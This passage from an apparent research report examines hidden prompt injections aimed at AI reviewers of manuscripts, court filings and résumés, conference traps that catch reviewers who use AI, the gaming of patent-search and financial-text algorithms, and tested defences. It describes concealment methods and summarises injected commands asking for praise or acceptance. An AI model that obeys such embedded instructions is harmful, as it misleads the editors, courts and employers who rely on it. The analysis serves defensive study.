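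Zhou and colleagues later tested these same four kinds of text. Ten of the 18 manuscripts used the plain command, which barely affected GPT-5.

Lin mentions one author who planned to withdraw a manuscript and another who defended the practice. *AI Manipulation of the Peer Review Process*, a commentary from a radiology newsletter, adds that several authors withdrew papers from preprint servers and conference proceedings, and that some apologised for "improper content". Several institutions opened investigations and promised guidelines on AI.

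Conferences had accepted some of the papers before anyone noticed the hidden prompts. This is weak evidence that the prompts worked. A conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions would accept four or five of 18 ordinary papers, and nobody knows which of the papers with hidden prompts an AI had reviewed.

### The 2026 retraction

In July 2025, Lin found no hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers or on four preprint servers for other fields (SSRN, PsyArXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv). By November 2026, there was a case in a journal and another on SSRN.

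An article published in October in the Taylor & Francis journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* contained commands to write a positive review immediately and to avoid mentioning anything negative (Jones, *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*, 2026). Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University, drew attention to it on LinkedIn. On 19 November, Taylor & Francis confirmed that it had retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies (Times Higher Education, *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation*, 2026).

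The five authors, from Northeast Forestry University in China, confirmed to the publisher that they had added the prompt to a revised version of the manuscript. *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) says the prompt was in white one-point type in the data-availability statement. Journals usually ask for a revision after a first round of reports, so those reports may have made the authors suspect that a reviewer was using AI. None of the news coverage establishes whether any reviewer did, so the paper's acceptance doesn't show that the prompt worked.

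The text also got past the publisher's staff and software. Arsel blames reviewers who don't read the papers assigned to them, and publishers who leave steps such as final copyediting to machines. Typesetting may have helped expose the prompt, because a journal sets accepted manuscripts in its own type, which could make white one-point text legible.

The SSRN case was harder to find. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, told Retraction Watch that he was searching Google Scholar for typical prompts "out of general curiosity". He searched one PDF for the word "ignore" and found a tiny text box inside a figure, in exactly the colour of the graph. The box contained a request for a "balanced but ultimately good" review, which would look less suspicious than the unmixed praise requested in most of the 2025 prompts. The journal version of the paper doesn't contain the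 text box.

That fits Lin's suspicion that authors use hidden prompts during review and delete them before publication. Conferences also keep most submissions private. The public cases therefore come mostly from authors who forgot to delete the prompt and used a phrase that someone later searched for. An author who wrote fake guidelines in the conference's own style and removed them before posting the preprint would probably never appear in a count like Lin's.

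Lin calls the 18 manuscripts a lower bound, not an estimate of how common the practice is. An estimate would require searching a complete set of submissions with a single method, as in the study that found hidden text in about 1% of résumés. The public cases probably also overrepresent blunt commands, which are the easiest text to find with a keyword search.

Institutions besides ICLR have begun to write rules on hidden prompts. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists new guidelines in South Korea that ban them.

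### The self-defence argument

Some authors said they hid the text to catch reviewers who were breaking the rules. One described it as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. If a conference bans AI reviewing, the hidden text affects only reviewers who break the ban, because the others never give the paper to a model.

Authors have reason to suspect that their reviewers use AI. A researcher quoted in The Washington Post's *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers* estimated that perhaps one paper in ten gets at least one ChatGPT review. In the same article, Gelman, another academic, called it understandable that some authors would respond by hiding prompts in their papers.

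Lin replies that the prompts consistently served the authors. A real trap would expose the reviewer without benefiting the paper, for example by telling the model to review a different one. All 18 manuscripts instead contained requests for praise or acceptance.

Hidden requests for praise are also a poor way to catch reviewers who use a model, because many human reviewers write positive reviews too, and an author has little reason to report a glowing review. Suppose a fifth of reviewers use a model, the model follows the hidden text 95% of the time, and half of human-written reviews are positive. A positive review then raises the probability that the reviewer used a model only from 20% to 32%. Suppose the text instead asked for an odd phrase that the model includes 80% of the time and one human in a thousand would write by chance. Finding that phrase would raise the probability to over 99%.

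The detailed outline is a slightly harder case because it could work as a detector. A review that listed exactly those four strengths and four trivial faults would be fairly recognisable. But the outline also included an instruction to advocate for acceptance, which detection doesn't require.

The self-defence argument also doesn't account for competing authors who did nothing wrong. When a reviewer breaks the rules by using AI, a paper with a hidden prompt gains an advantage over theirs. The argument applies only where AI reviewing is forbidden. According to figures Lin cites, 46% of the top 100 medical journals explicitly banned it, 32% allowed it within limits and 22% gave no guidance.

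A fair trap should ask for something that a human reviewer would almost never write and that has no bearing on the verdict. Lin suggests that journals could have the model replace a Latin letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic one, which software could then find in the review. An author setting a trap could also tell the editor in advance. This would do an honest author no harm, but it would be very awkward for one whose text asked for a recommendation to accept.

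The wording of a hidden prompt doesn't prove bad intent, though, because some authors may have copied it without much thought. Lin seems to have become more cautious about this. The first version of *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* called the practice a new form of research misconduct and said that the wording "indicates intent to manipulate". The published version calls it a questionable research practice, a less serious category, and avoids attributing intent.

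### Traps set by conferences

Conference organisers can use the same method with less of a conflict of interest, since they don't gain from a good review of any particular paper. They send reviewers PDFs containing a hidden instruction for language models to include certain phrases in the review. If a submitted review contains the phrases, the reviewer probably gave the paper to a model and copied the result.

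ICML 2026 hid prompts in every submission to catch reviewers who used AI when they weren't supposed to. Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair, said in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) that the prompts caught hundreds of reviewers. The organisers threw out their reviews and rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of all submissions, for violations of the policy on AI reviewing. These were presumably the offending reviewers' own papers, since large AI conferences often require authors to review.

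The number of reviewers caught is a minimum count of those who used AI, because anyone who rewrote the AI's review in their own words, or noticed the odd phrases and deleted them, would not have been caught.

NeurIPS 2026 used a similar trap. The conference forbids reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because that breaches confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research. The hidden text asked for phrases such as "The claims of the paper". The Transmitter does not report how many reviewers were caught, and the organisers declined to discuss details in case doing so made the trap less effective.

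A cheating reviewer is unlikely to notice such an ordinary phrase, but honest reviewers may write it too. If one honest review in 50 contained a given phrase by chance, checking 50,000 honest reviews for that phrase would produce 1,000 false accusations. Requiring two such phrases would reduce this to 20, if they occur independently, so organisers should look for a combination of phrases and have a person check each match.

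The false accusation that did become public was against authors. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts the papers he reviews into Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. He found a prompt in the first of the eight NeurIPS papers he was reviewing, assumed the authors had put it there, and rejected the paper. He reversed the rejection after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading about the trap on Reddit. The organisers say they tell any reviewer who asks not to penalise the paper. But a reviewer who is sure the authors are guilty may not ask, and Auer thinks other papers may have been rejected for this reason.

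Auer also objects to traps in principle. He wrote that a trap presuming bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, thinks traps may filter out some bad reviews, but that using them blames reviewers for wider problems with peer review. She had found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. Reusing one prompt makes the trap easier to evade, because reviewers can learn about it from a single post online.

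Shah reports "overwhelming support" from researchers who were tired of reviewers pasting in AI text without any effort. He ran the ICML scheme, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the article also includes only a few critics. Some of the damage to trust seems avoidable. If organisers announced that they might add hidden text, without revealing the phrases, reviewers like Auer would know not to blame the authors. The announcement would also warn reviewers who cheat, but deterring them is part of the aim.

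In their paper *ChatGPT*, Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues had proposed this kind of trap in December 2025 under the name "inject-and-detect". They call it a reliable signal but give no test results for it. They did test a separate tool for finding text that authors had hidden in their papers. Like the page comparison used on résumés, it checks the extracted text against the rendered page. It then looks for passages that resemble instructions. The tool correctly classified all 20 ICLR papers in the test, ten of them clean and ten in which the researchers had hidden an instruction themselves.

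Ten manipulated papers are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 25%. ICML's experience is therefore the best evidence that traps catch reviewers who use AI, but it doesn't show what share of those reviewers they catch.

Traps may also stop working as models improve, because they depend on the same weakness that manipulative authors exploit. A model that ignores all instructions inside a document would ignore the organisers' too. Models might still follow a harmless instruction to include a phrase after they have learned to refuse requests for a high score, but organisers would need to keep testing this on current models.

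### Court filings

In 2025, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel read about instructions hidden in white text in academic papers and wondered whether litigants would try it next. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, he called this a thought exercise and hoped it would "prove unnecessary". Within about a year, courts in Brazil and Connecticut had each punished someone for hiding instructions in a court filing.

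The Connecticut case is *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the company over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. A court clerk had denied his request for a default, a ruling against a party that fails to respond properly. On 24 July 2026 Elliott filed a new motion for default, with hidden text instructing any AI model that reviewed the document to agree with it and work towards reversing the clerk's decision. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the text was repeated so that a model would process the instructions several times.

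Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text when he noticed unusual white space while reading the documents on paper, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026). The text was in 3-point type, and a single sentence of it might have gone unnoticed, but there was enough to leave visible gaps.

The judge ordered Elliott to explain at a hearing why the court should not impose a sanction, and warned against concealing text. Elliott's next filing contained more white text, this time nonsense. On the morning of the hearing, Elliott filed a hidden link to a video and another hidden message, in which Elliott said "hi" and hoped the court couldn't see it.

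At the hearing, Elliott claimed to have been auditing the court's AI systems as a "dutiful citizen". Some of the court's orders had consisted only of the word "DENIED", which Elliott said had raised doubts about whether anyone was reading the filings. Elliott also said the later messages were jokes. The judge didn't find this account credible.

Elliott defended the instruction more fully in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, arguing that either the court had no AI reviewer and nobody would ever find the text, or it had one and the text would confirm this. This ignores the possibility that an AI reviewer obeyed the text and helped Elliott win the motion. It also has the same flaw as the authors' self-defence argument, because Elliott could not have told from a favourable ruling whether an AI had been involved. Asking for an odd phrase in the ruling would have been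 a much better audit.

The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the hidden text could not have influenced a ruling. Its decision, issued on 6 August, concerned only the attempt. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the decision at length. Connecticut's new rule on AI in court requires people to check what a model produces, because the known danger was invented case citations, but it doesn't mention manipulating what goes into a model. The judge relied instead on the court's inherent authority and the duty of candour, and compared the hidden text to a secret communication with the court that the other side can't answer.

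He also treated the hiding as evidence of malicious purpose, since Elliott could have addressed any AI in plain, visible words. This is less convincing than the argument from the wording, because an honest trap has to be hidden too. But the comparison with a secret communication doesn't depend on intent. Elliott was a party to the case, and New York Bariatric's lawyers might have used AI to read the same document.

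404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When asked afterwards whether the filing contained a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed one and ignored it. This was one trial of one model, and the reply is poor evidence that the model noticed the injection while deciding the case, because it came after a leading question.

The court sanctioned Elliott by withdrawing permission to file electronically. QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) reports that Elliott now has to file on paper and in person, but may continue the case and still use AI to prepare documents. The remedy suits the offence fairly well, because white text doesn't show on a printed page. But Elliott told 404 Media that light grey text might survive printing and scanning.

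The judge cited an earlier Brazilian labour court decision, which he had translated with Google's Gemini. In that case, lawyers had hidden text asking for only superficial scrutiny, and the court's AI system flagged it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. This is the only one of these cases in which an AI system is known to have read the hidden text before a person found it.

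The Brazilian lawyers received a heavier penalty than Elliott. The judge fined them 10% of the value of the claim, or about $16,000, and *Prompt Injection in a Brazilian Courtroom* reports that the judge also notified the state bar and the regional court's disciplinary body. A referral to the bar may deter lawyers more than the fine, because they can lose the right to practise. That threat doesn't apply to a litigant without a lawyer. The Connecticut court chose the narrowest measure it thought would stop the hidden text while leaving the lawsuit open.

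## Observational evidence: patent applications and company filings read by machines

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) uses AI search on every patent application, whereas the Connecticut court didn't use AI to read its filings. Investors began using software to scan company reports for trading signals even earlier than the USPTO adopted AI search. In both settings, most submitters are professionals with lawyers, and they face legal penalties for some kinds of dishonesty.

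### AI at the USPTO

A patent application describes an invention and ends with claims, numbered sentences that define what the applicant would own. The examiner has to search for prior art, meaning anything already public that shows the same invention or makes it obvious. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office introduced its first AI search tool in 2021 and made AI search mandatory for every application in July 2025, according to its director's testimony to Congress (Squires, 2026, *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*).

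The two main search features work from text. With one, the examiner picks a relevant document and gets a list of similar ones. With the other, Similarity Search, the examiner selects a passage from the application, such as the abstract, and gets similar patent documents. OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO*, a law firm newsletter, points out that Similarity Search does not use the drawings, which often show a mechanical invention more clearly than the text does.

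These tools don't score the application or recommend a decision. AI judges favored cover letters that resembled the job advertisement, whereas a patent applicant does better if the search finds nothing similar. A search that misses the crucial document is also hard to notice, because the examiner has no reason to suspect that the document exists. An editor, by contrast, can compare an inflated AI review with a human one.

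It's unclear how much the tools improve searches. Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025) quotes an official who said they had been used almost 850,000 times in the year to February 2025. But the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight of Its Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the USPTO tracked how many examiners used AI search, not whether their searches got better. The USPTO had spent about $71.5 million on the search tool by July 2024. Among survey respondents who had used the two features, 40% were satisfied with the first and 36% with the second, Similarity Search. Only about a fifth of examiners responded, so these percentages may not represent the rest.

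The auditors also found no risk management plan specific to AI. The office relied on its ordinary approval process for software, which covers cybersecurity and privacy. That process could stop someone from breaking into the search system, but it wouldn't reveal whether unusual wording could lower a document's search ranking. The USPTO accepted the audit's recommendations. Squires later testified that AI had helped examiners cite foreign prior art more often, a sign of broader searches, though he gave no figures.

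By late 2026 the office was using AI for much more than search. *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* (Will, 2026) reports that the office's language model, Scout, had more than 7,000 regular users and that another tool had summarised over 100,000 applications for examiners. The office was also considering having AI draft office actions, the letters in which examiners explain their objections. In October its acting patents commissioner said that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review process to one year (quoted in Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). The average in February was 27.9 months.

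The office says that examiners lead and AI assists. How well this protects against a poor search depends partly on how much time examiners have. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, describes a drive to cut the backlog of unexamined applications, which fell from about 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026. As part of that drive, the office has expanded AI search, reduced training and required examiners to review more applications. Examiners and others told GAO that the reduced training and higher workload could lower the quality of examination. Hurried examiners may also be more likely to check only the top results on the AI's list.

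### Search results before examination

In October 2025 the USPTO began a pilot, described in its *Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025), that showed applicants some of its AI search results. The applicant asked to take part on the day of filing. Before an examiner started work, an internal AI tool compared the application's description, claims, abstract and technical classification with US and foreign patent documents. The office then sent the applicant a list of up to ten documents, ranked by relevance, and put a copy in the application file.

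The office first planned to accept at least 1,600 applications into the pilot and later raised this to 3,200, which is under 1% of the roughly 475,000 it receives in a year. It extended the deadline from April to June to collect more information (USPTO, 2026). By late November, the USPTO page for the pilot listed it as closed and gave no results.

Applicants didn't have to respond to the list, but they could amend the application, ask to delay examination, or abandon the application and get some of their fees back. An amendment can change the claims, but it can't add new matter, meaning anything that wasn't in the application as filed. This rule makes the pilot quite different from the experiments in which a model rewrote most of a paper.

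Suppose an application claims an ice cream maker with a rotating drum that holds coolant. The description also mentions a blade that stops when the mixture thickens. The AI's list includes an older patent for a machine with the same drum and coolant but no such blade.

The applicant could narrow the claim to machines that also have the self-stopping blade. The older patent would then no longer show everything in the claim, although the examiner might still consider the blade an obvious addition. The applicant would give up any right to machines without the blade, and the public would keep what it already had. The office hopes applicants will narrow their claims this way. If the applicant thought of a better blade only after filing, it would be too late to add it.

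Alternatively, the applicant could call the drum a "revolving vessel" and the coolant a "thermal medium". The claim would still cover roughly the same machines, and the older patent would still show all of them. If the new words made the older patent rank lower in a search, the applicant's chances would improve without any change in what the applicant deserves. In the notation used earlier, narrowing raises the merit V, while rewording raises only f.

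An examiner can distinguish a substantive amendment from one meant to avoid a search by asking whether it changes what the claim covers. But one amendment can do both, and applicants often have good reasons to choose unusual terms, since a new invention may not have a standard vocabulary. An examiner who saw only the final wording would find it hard to prove that the applicant chose it to avoid a search.

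Foley & Lardner's *USPTO's AI Search Pilot May Reshape Patent Filing Strategy* (2026), an article by patent lawyers, discusses only legitimate responses: narrowing claims, clarifying the description and dropping weak applications. It also warns against narrowing too soon, because the search tool ranks documents by similarity and doesn't decide whether they would legally block a claim. An applicant who narrows a claim unnecessarily may give up protection they were entitled to.

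### Limits on evading the search

The pilot gave applicants little chance to practise against the search. It provided only one list per application, whereas the rewriting experiments gave repeated feedback, and it capped petitions at three per inventor.

Rewording also came too late to remove any of the ten documents from the list. They were already in the file, and the examiner would consider them in the same way as other documents in the office's search files. New wording could affect only later searches, where it might keep the examiner from finding a document that had ranked eleventh or lower.

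This protection has a gap when an applicant files a continuing application, which uses the same description with new claims. According to the USPTO's page, examiners of the new application won't necessarily consider documents from the earlier list unless the first examiner or the applicant formally cited them. An applicant who relied on this gap would take a legal risk, because US applicants have a duty to disclose prior art that they know is important to their claims.

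Crouch (2025), in *Automated Search Pilot*, compares the pilot with his own proposal for a comprehensive automated examination before filing. That could save applicants and examiners a lot of wasted work. But it would also give applicants more freedom than the pilot does, because nothing in an application is fixed before filing. An applicant could rewrite the description as well as the claims, and the office would have no original version for comparison.

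The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General criticised the USPTO for not releasing its AI search features to the public, even though the agency had said it would and the law requires public access to its search systems. With access, inventors could find out that an idea wasn't new before paying a lawyer. Applicants could also test as many versions of a claim as they liked and file the one that returned the fewest relevant documents.

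Synonyms alone might not be a very effective way to avoid the tool. The USPTO trained it partly on examiners' citations and human similarity ratings, so it may match documents that describe the same thing in different words. But its training documents probably include few claims worded specifically to avoid it.

### Measuring whether applicants steer the tools

The USPTO plans to evaluate how the pilot's list affects applicants' later decisions, how useful applicants find it, and whether the office could produce it on a larger scale. The plan doesn't mention claims reworded to escape the search, and the 2025 audit examined governance, not resistance to manipulation. So neither can show how often applicants reword claims for this purpose or whether it works.

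The office could test the second question fairly easily. It could take old applications where examiners found a document that blocked the claims, have patent lawyers reword the claims without changing what they cover, and see how far the document falls in the ranking. A second set, reworded only for clarity, would show how much ordinary editing changes the ranking.

The pilot's records could help answer the first question. Once the office publishes an application, anyone can read its file, including the AI's list. Researchers could then check whether applicants who received a list narrowed their claims or only changed the vocabulary. They would need a comparison group, because patent lawyers amend claims for many reasons.

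Challenges to granted patents are another source of evidence. The USPTO now invites challengers to explain which databases and queries they used to find their evidence. When a challenger finds a document that the examiner missed, the office could check how its AI search ranks that document and whether unusual wording explains the miss. The sample would be small and unrepresentative, because challengers filed only about 1,400 petitions in fiscal year 2025 and people mostly challenge valuable patents.

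A patent application's wording could also affect how it is classified. The USPTO uses AI to identify which technical categories an application's claims fall under, and these classifications help determine which examiner receives the application and how much time that examiner gets. An applicant might prefer an examiner from a different field, or one with less time. Examiners can challenge a wrong classification, but only 56% of those who answered the auditors' survey knew that AI was involved. The audit doesn't report whether applicants try to influence the classifications.

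Tools that summarise applications or draft text about them could matter more than search tools in the long run, because they are much closer to the AI reviewers in the experiments. Other regulators have similar tools, such as Elsa, a language-model assistant that the US Food and Drug Administration introduced for its staff in June 2025. Its announced uses included summarising reports of side effects and comparing drug labels. A summary that left out a weakness could mislead an official even if the official still made every decision. Results from patent search can't show how likely that is, because finding similar documents is a different task from summarising one.

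### Company reports with machine readers

The best evidence that regulated submitters adapt to machine readers comes from finance. US public companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which posts them online. Automated downloads of these reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied whether companies wrote differently as a result.

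"How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening" uses about 439,000 company reports from 2003 to 2016 and the Securities and Exchange Commission's records of who downloaded them. It classifies a visitor as a machine if the records identified it as a web crawler or if its internet address downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day. For each report, the paper counts machine downloads in the first week. This count is an upper limit on machine reading, because some programs may only have stored the files.

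Two other measures didn't depend on downloads. One was the share of a company's stock owned by investors who advertised jobs requiring AI skills. The other was the supply of workers with IT degrees in the states where its investors had their headquarters. That supply is unlikely to affect how a company formats its reports except through its investors.

The first change was in format. Cao and colleagues scored reports on how easily software could separate tables from text, extract numbers and identify each table's contents. The score also covered whether a report was complete without external exhibits and how much of it used standard characters. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in the score. Other downloads had no meaningful relationship with the score. Trading also began sooner after the release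 of reports with more machine downloads, which suggests that at least some of those downloads were made for investors.

Nobody needs to prevent this kind of adaptation, since a table that software can read correctly is better for everyone. Changes in tone are more concerning.

### The 2011 word list

Investors' software has often measured a report's tone by counting negative words. Early researchers used a general dictionary from Harvard, which works poorly for finance because it treats routine accounting words such as "liability" as negative. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a word list made for financial documents, which became standard in both research and investors' algorithms.

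Cao and colleagues used this to test whether companies were writing for machines. If they were, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding words on the new list after 2011, but not words that only the Harvard dictionary counted as negative. The table shows results they presented in 2020, which compare each company with itself over time. A negative number means that more machine downloads were associated with fewer negative words.

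| Negative words counted with | Before the list came out | Additional change afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance list | −0.019 | −0.050 |
| Harvard dictionary | −0.008 | +0.029 |
| Finance minus Harvard | −0.011 | −0.079 |

The second row is the most useful for working out the cause. Among companies with many machine readers, use of Harvard's negative words rose slightly after 2011. If these companies had been reporting better news, their use of both kinds of negative words should have fallen. They seem to have changed which negative words they used without becoming more positive overall.

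The paper's claim that companies avoided the listed words only after 2011 is slightly too strong, because its figures show a small relationship before then. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, which only requires the two groups of companies to have been on similar trends. A graph of the companies with the most and fewest machine downloads shows roughly parallel trends until 2010 and a clear split afterwards.

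Companies with more machine readers also cut back on words from Loughran and McDonald's other lists: words about lawsuits and uncertainty, weak words such as "possibly", and strong ones such as "always". Frequent use of the words in each of these categories predicted some kind of trouble, such as fraud or a lawsuit, so a company writing for the algorithms would have had a reason to avoid them all. A company that only wanted to sound confident would have had no reason to avoid "always".

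The effect was stronger in companies that were about to raise money and weaker in those at higher risk of being sued. The earlier condition for audits and penalties roughly predicts this pattern, because the gain G is larger in the first case and the expected penalty is larger in the second.

### How far the causal claim goes

The evidence that companies responded to the list is fairly strong, but machine readers were not assigned to companies at random. The companies with the most machine downloads in 2016 included Campbell Soup, Cisco and Tyson Foods, which may have had more sophisticated investor-relations departments than most. Those departments might have adopted the list because human analysts were talking about it. Another event in 2011 could explain the result only if it mainly affected companies with many machine readers and changed their use of finance-negative words but not of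 words on Harvard's list.

The evidence on format is weaker because there was no equivalent of the word list to test it. A well-run company might both produce tidy files and attract more investors who use software. The measure based on where investors have their headquarters gave similar results, which reduces this concern.

The study also doesn't show that anyone was misled. Replacing a listed word with a synonym might leave a human reader's understanding unchanged, or it might soften a real warning. Nobody rated how accurately the reports described the companies, and the rewriting experiments have the same gap. Cao and colleagues argue that investors can still learn something from tone because companies differ in what they gain or lose by managing it.

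A public word list is also unusually easy to evade, because a company can look up the words and delete them without running the investor's software. The paper's test with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is more relevant to current AI reviewers because BERT has no list to look up. After 2018, negative tone as measured by BERT fell more at companies whose investors had more AI capability. This test used only the two investor measures, because the download data ended in 2017. Some companies reportedly ran draft reports through algorithms before publishing them, which would explain how they could adapt.

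Executives may have adapted their speech too. In about 43,000 recordings of earnings calls, voice-analysis software rated managers' speech as more positive and slightly more excited at companies expected to have more machine readers. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, said he had been coached to avoid words that algorithms might pick up.

Evidence from the period of modern language models is thinner. *Is AI Coming for your MD&A?* (2025) describes a study in which Keren Bar-Hava of Hebrew University analyzed 108 management reports by 27 large US companies from 2021 to 2024. The reports' tone grew steadily more positive, even when results got worse. This looks like writing for AI, but executives have always had reasons to present bad results favorably. All 27 companies also had machine readers, so the study can't show what companies without them would have done.

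Cao, Liang and Moon argue in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions* that machine readers could leave managers less discretion over financial statements, because numbers are easier to verify than tone. Software can easily compare a company's figures with earlier years and with its competitors'. A company with many machine readers might therefore become more careful with its numbers while it polishes the text around them.

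## Defences: what has been tested and what an adaptive submitter can still do

An overseer can defend against optimized submissions when software reads the file, when it builds the prompt, when the model scores the submission, or afterwards. Defences at the earliest stages need few resources and work mainly against hidden text. None of them stops a submitter from rewriting the visible text, and the proposed defences against this need more resources and are mostly untested.

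### Reading what a person would see

Hidden text reaches the model only if the software extracts it. If the software turns each page into an image and gives the model nothing else, white text on a white page is as invisible to the model as to a person. Zhou and colleagues say this would stop white text like theirs from reaching the model, but they didn't test it. The method blocks hidden instructions and hidden data equally well, because nobody has to interpret the hidden text, but it doesn't block altered figures.

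The main drawback is lower accuracy, so the AAAI system also gave its model a plain-text version of each paper. But a system that receives both versions is exposed to the hidden text again.

The alternative is to keep the extracted text and compare it with the visible page, as hireEZ's page-comparison detector does. An overseer who finds a mismatch can accuse the submitter or delete the hidden text. Deleting is much safer, because an honest applicant loses nothing if the text was left over from a template. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of cleaning for résumés and advises employers to keep the original file so that someone can check what the software removed.

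Some invisible text is legitimate, such as the text layer that scanned documents often have behind the page image so that people can search them. A rule that removes all invisible text would delete all the text in such a document, but comparing the text layer with the visible page would keep it, because the same words appear in the scan.

### Keeping the document out of the instructions

A prompt injection works only if the model treats some of the submitter's text as instructions. Filters try to remove dangerous text before that happens. Channel separation tries to keep the model from treating any of the submitter's text as instructions, whatever it contains.

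*ResumeShield*, a September 2026 paper and free software tool by the independent researcher Jay Barach, combines the two. It cleans each résumé in four stages:

1. It keeps only the text that a browser would display, and drops hidden elements, comments and metadata.
2. It deletes invisible characters and converts look-alike letters from other alphabets back to Latin ones.
3. It redacts phrases that address the evaluator instead of describing the candidate, leaving a mark where each one was.
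4. It puts what remains between two markers, which Barach calls a fence. The employer's instructions state that everything inside the fence is data and that the model must never follow commands found there. The software also removes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so that a candidate can't close the fence early.

A separate detector gives each résumé a risk score for people to look at. The cleaning doesn't depend on the detector, so a résumé it misses still goes inside the fence.

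Barach tested the tool on 32 clean synthetic résumés and 72 that contained an injected instruction. The instructions were placed in nine different ways. Half used well-known phrasings, and half were worded to avoid the tool's own filter. Barach counted an attack as successful if the screener obeyed the instruction, if the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or if the candidate moved up to the top verdict. This is a better measure than counting how many injections got through, since an injection does no harm if it doesn't change the screener's assessment.

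| Stages in use | Successful attacks out of 72 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 72 |
| Redacting phrases only | 44 |
| Removing undisplayed text only | 24 |
| All three filters, no fence | 12 |
| Fence only | 0 |
| Filters and fence | 0 |

The detector caught 68 of the 72 and flagged none of the clean résumés. The four it missed were all visible to a recruiter. The whole process took under half a millisecond per résumé and added about 55 tokens to the prompt.

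The zeros are very weak evidence about real systems, because the screener was a short program rather than a language model. Barach wrote it to obey instructions outside the fence and ignore those inside it, so the fence could not have failed. Barach acknowledges this and expects the fence to work only partly with a commercial model.

Barach still argues that the conclusion that separation works better than filtering carries over to real models. The filters alone let through 12 of the 72 attacks, so the fence alone would do better only if the model obeyed text inside it less than about 17% of the time. At 20%, the fence alone would let through about 14 attacks, but combining it with the filters would let through only two or three, which is a good reason to use both.

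The résumés were also short, averaging 462 characters, or perhaps 80 words. The first version can't read PDF or Word files, which is how most people send a résumé. Barach set the detector's weights by hand. It flagged none of the 32 clean résumés, but a false-alarm rate of up to about 9% could have produced the same result, so the test doesn't establish that false alarms are rare. The fence also does nothing about an invented qualification in visible text, which the model will evaluate as data, as it is supposed to.

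### Warnings and training

An overseer can also warn the model about manipulation or train it to resist. Mu and colleagues tried both with an open model on 150 job-candidate pairs. The model rated each candidate "not a match", "potential match" or "strong match", and an attack counted as successful if it raised the rating by at least one level.

The warning was one sentence telling the model to classify anyone who tried to cheat as "not a match". The training used 10,000 ordinary requests from a general dataset, with an unrelated instruction inserted into the material that came with each one. The model was trained to point out the inserted instruction. None of the training examples were résumés.

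| | No defence | Warning | Training | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden command | 31% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Hidden false experience | 41% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| Hidden keywords | 16% | 8% | 12% | 7% |
| Hidden changes to the job requirements | 81% | 81% | 55% | 41% |
| Unmanipulated candidates classed as a match | 46% | 34% | 36% | 27% |

The last row shows the effect on honest applicants. Mu and colleagues report that the combined defence raised false rejections by 19.4 percentage points. But only 46.2% of these candidates passed without it, so the defence removed about 42% of the honest applicants who would otherwise have got through. Few employers would accept that to stop something that about 1% of applicants do. The wording of the warning may be partly responsible, because it told the model to punish suspected cheating. Telling the model to ignore the suspicious text and judge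 the rest might have caused fewer false rejections.

*SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained a reviewer of scientific papers against an opponent, a model that learned to write inserted text that raised the reviewer's scores. The reviewer then learned to give each manipulated paper the same review it had given the clean version. The two models repeated this for several rounds. For comparison, another copy of the reviewer trained for only one round. The tests used papers from ICLR 2024, and the table shows the results against the opponent that did the most damage.

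| Reviewer | Rejected papers wrongly accepted | Accepted papers wrongly rejected | Rank correlation with human scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence, clean papers | 30% | 46% | 0.37 |
| No defence, manipulated papers | 56% | 15% | 0.34 |
| One round of training, manipulated papers | 47% | 28% | 0.35 |
| *SafeReview*, manipulated papers | 45% | 22% | 0.40 |
| *SafeReview*, clean papers | 30% | 37% | 0.39 |

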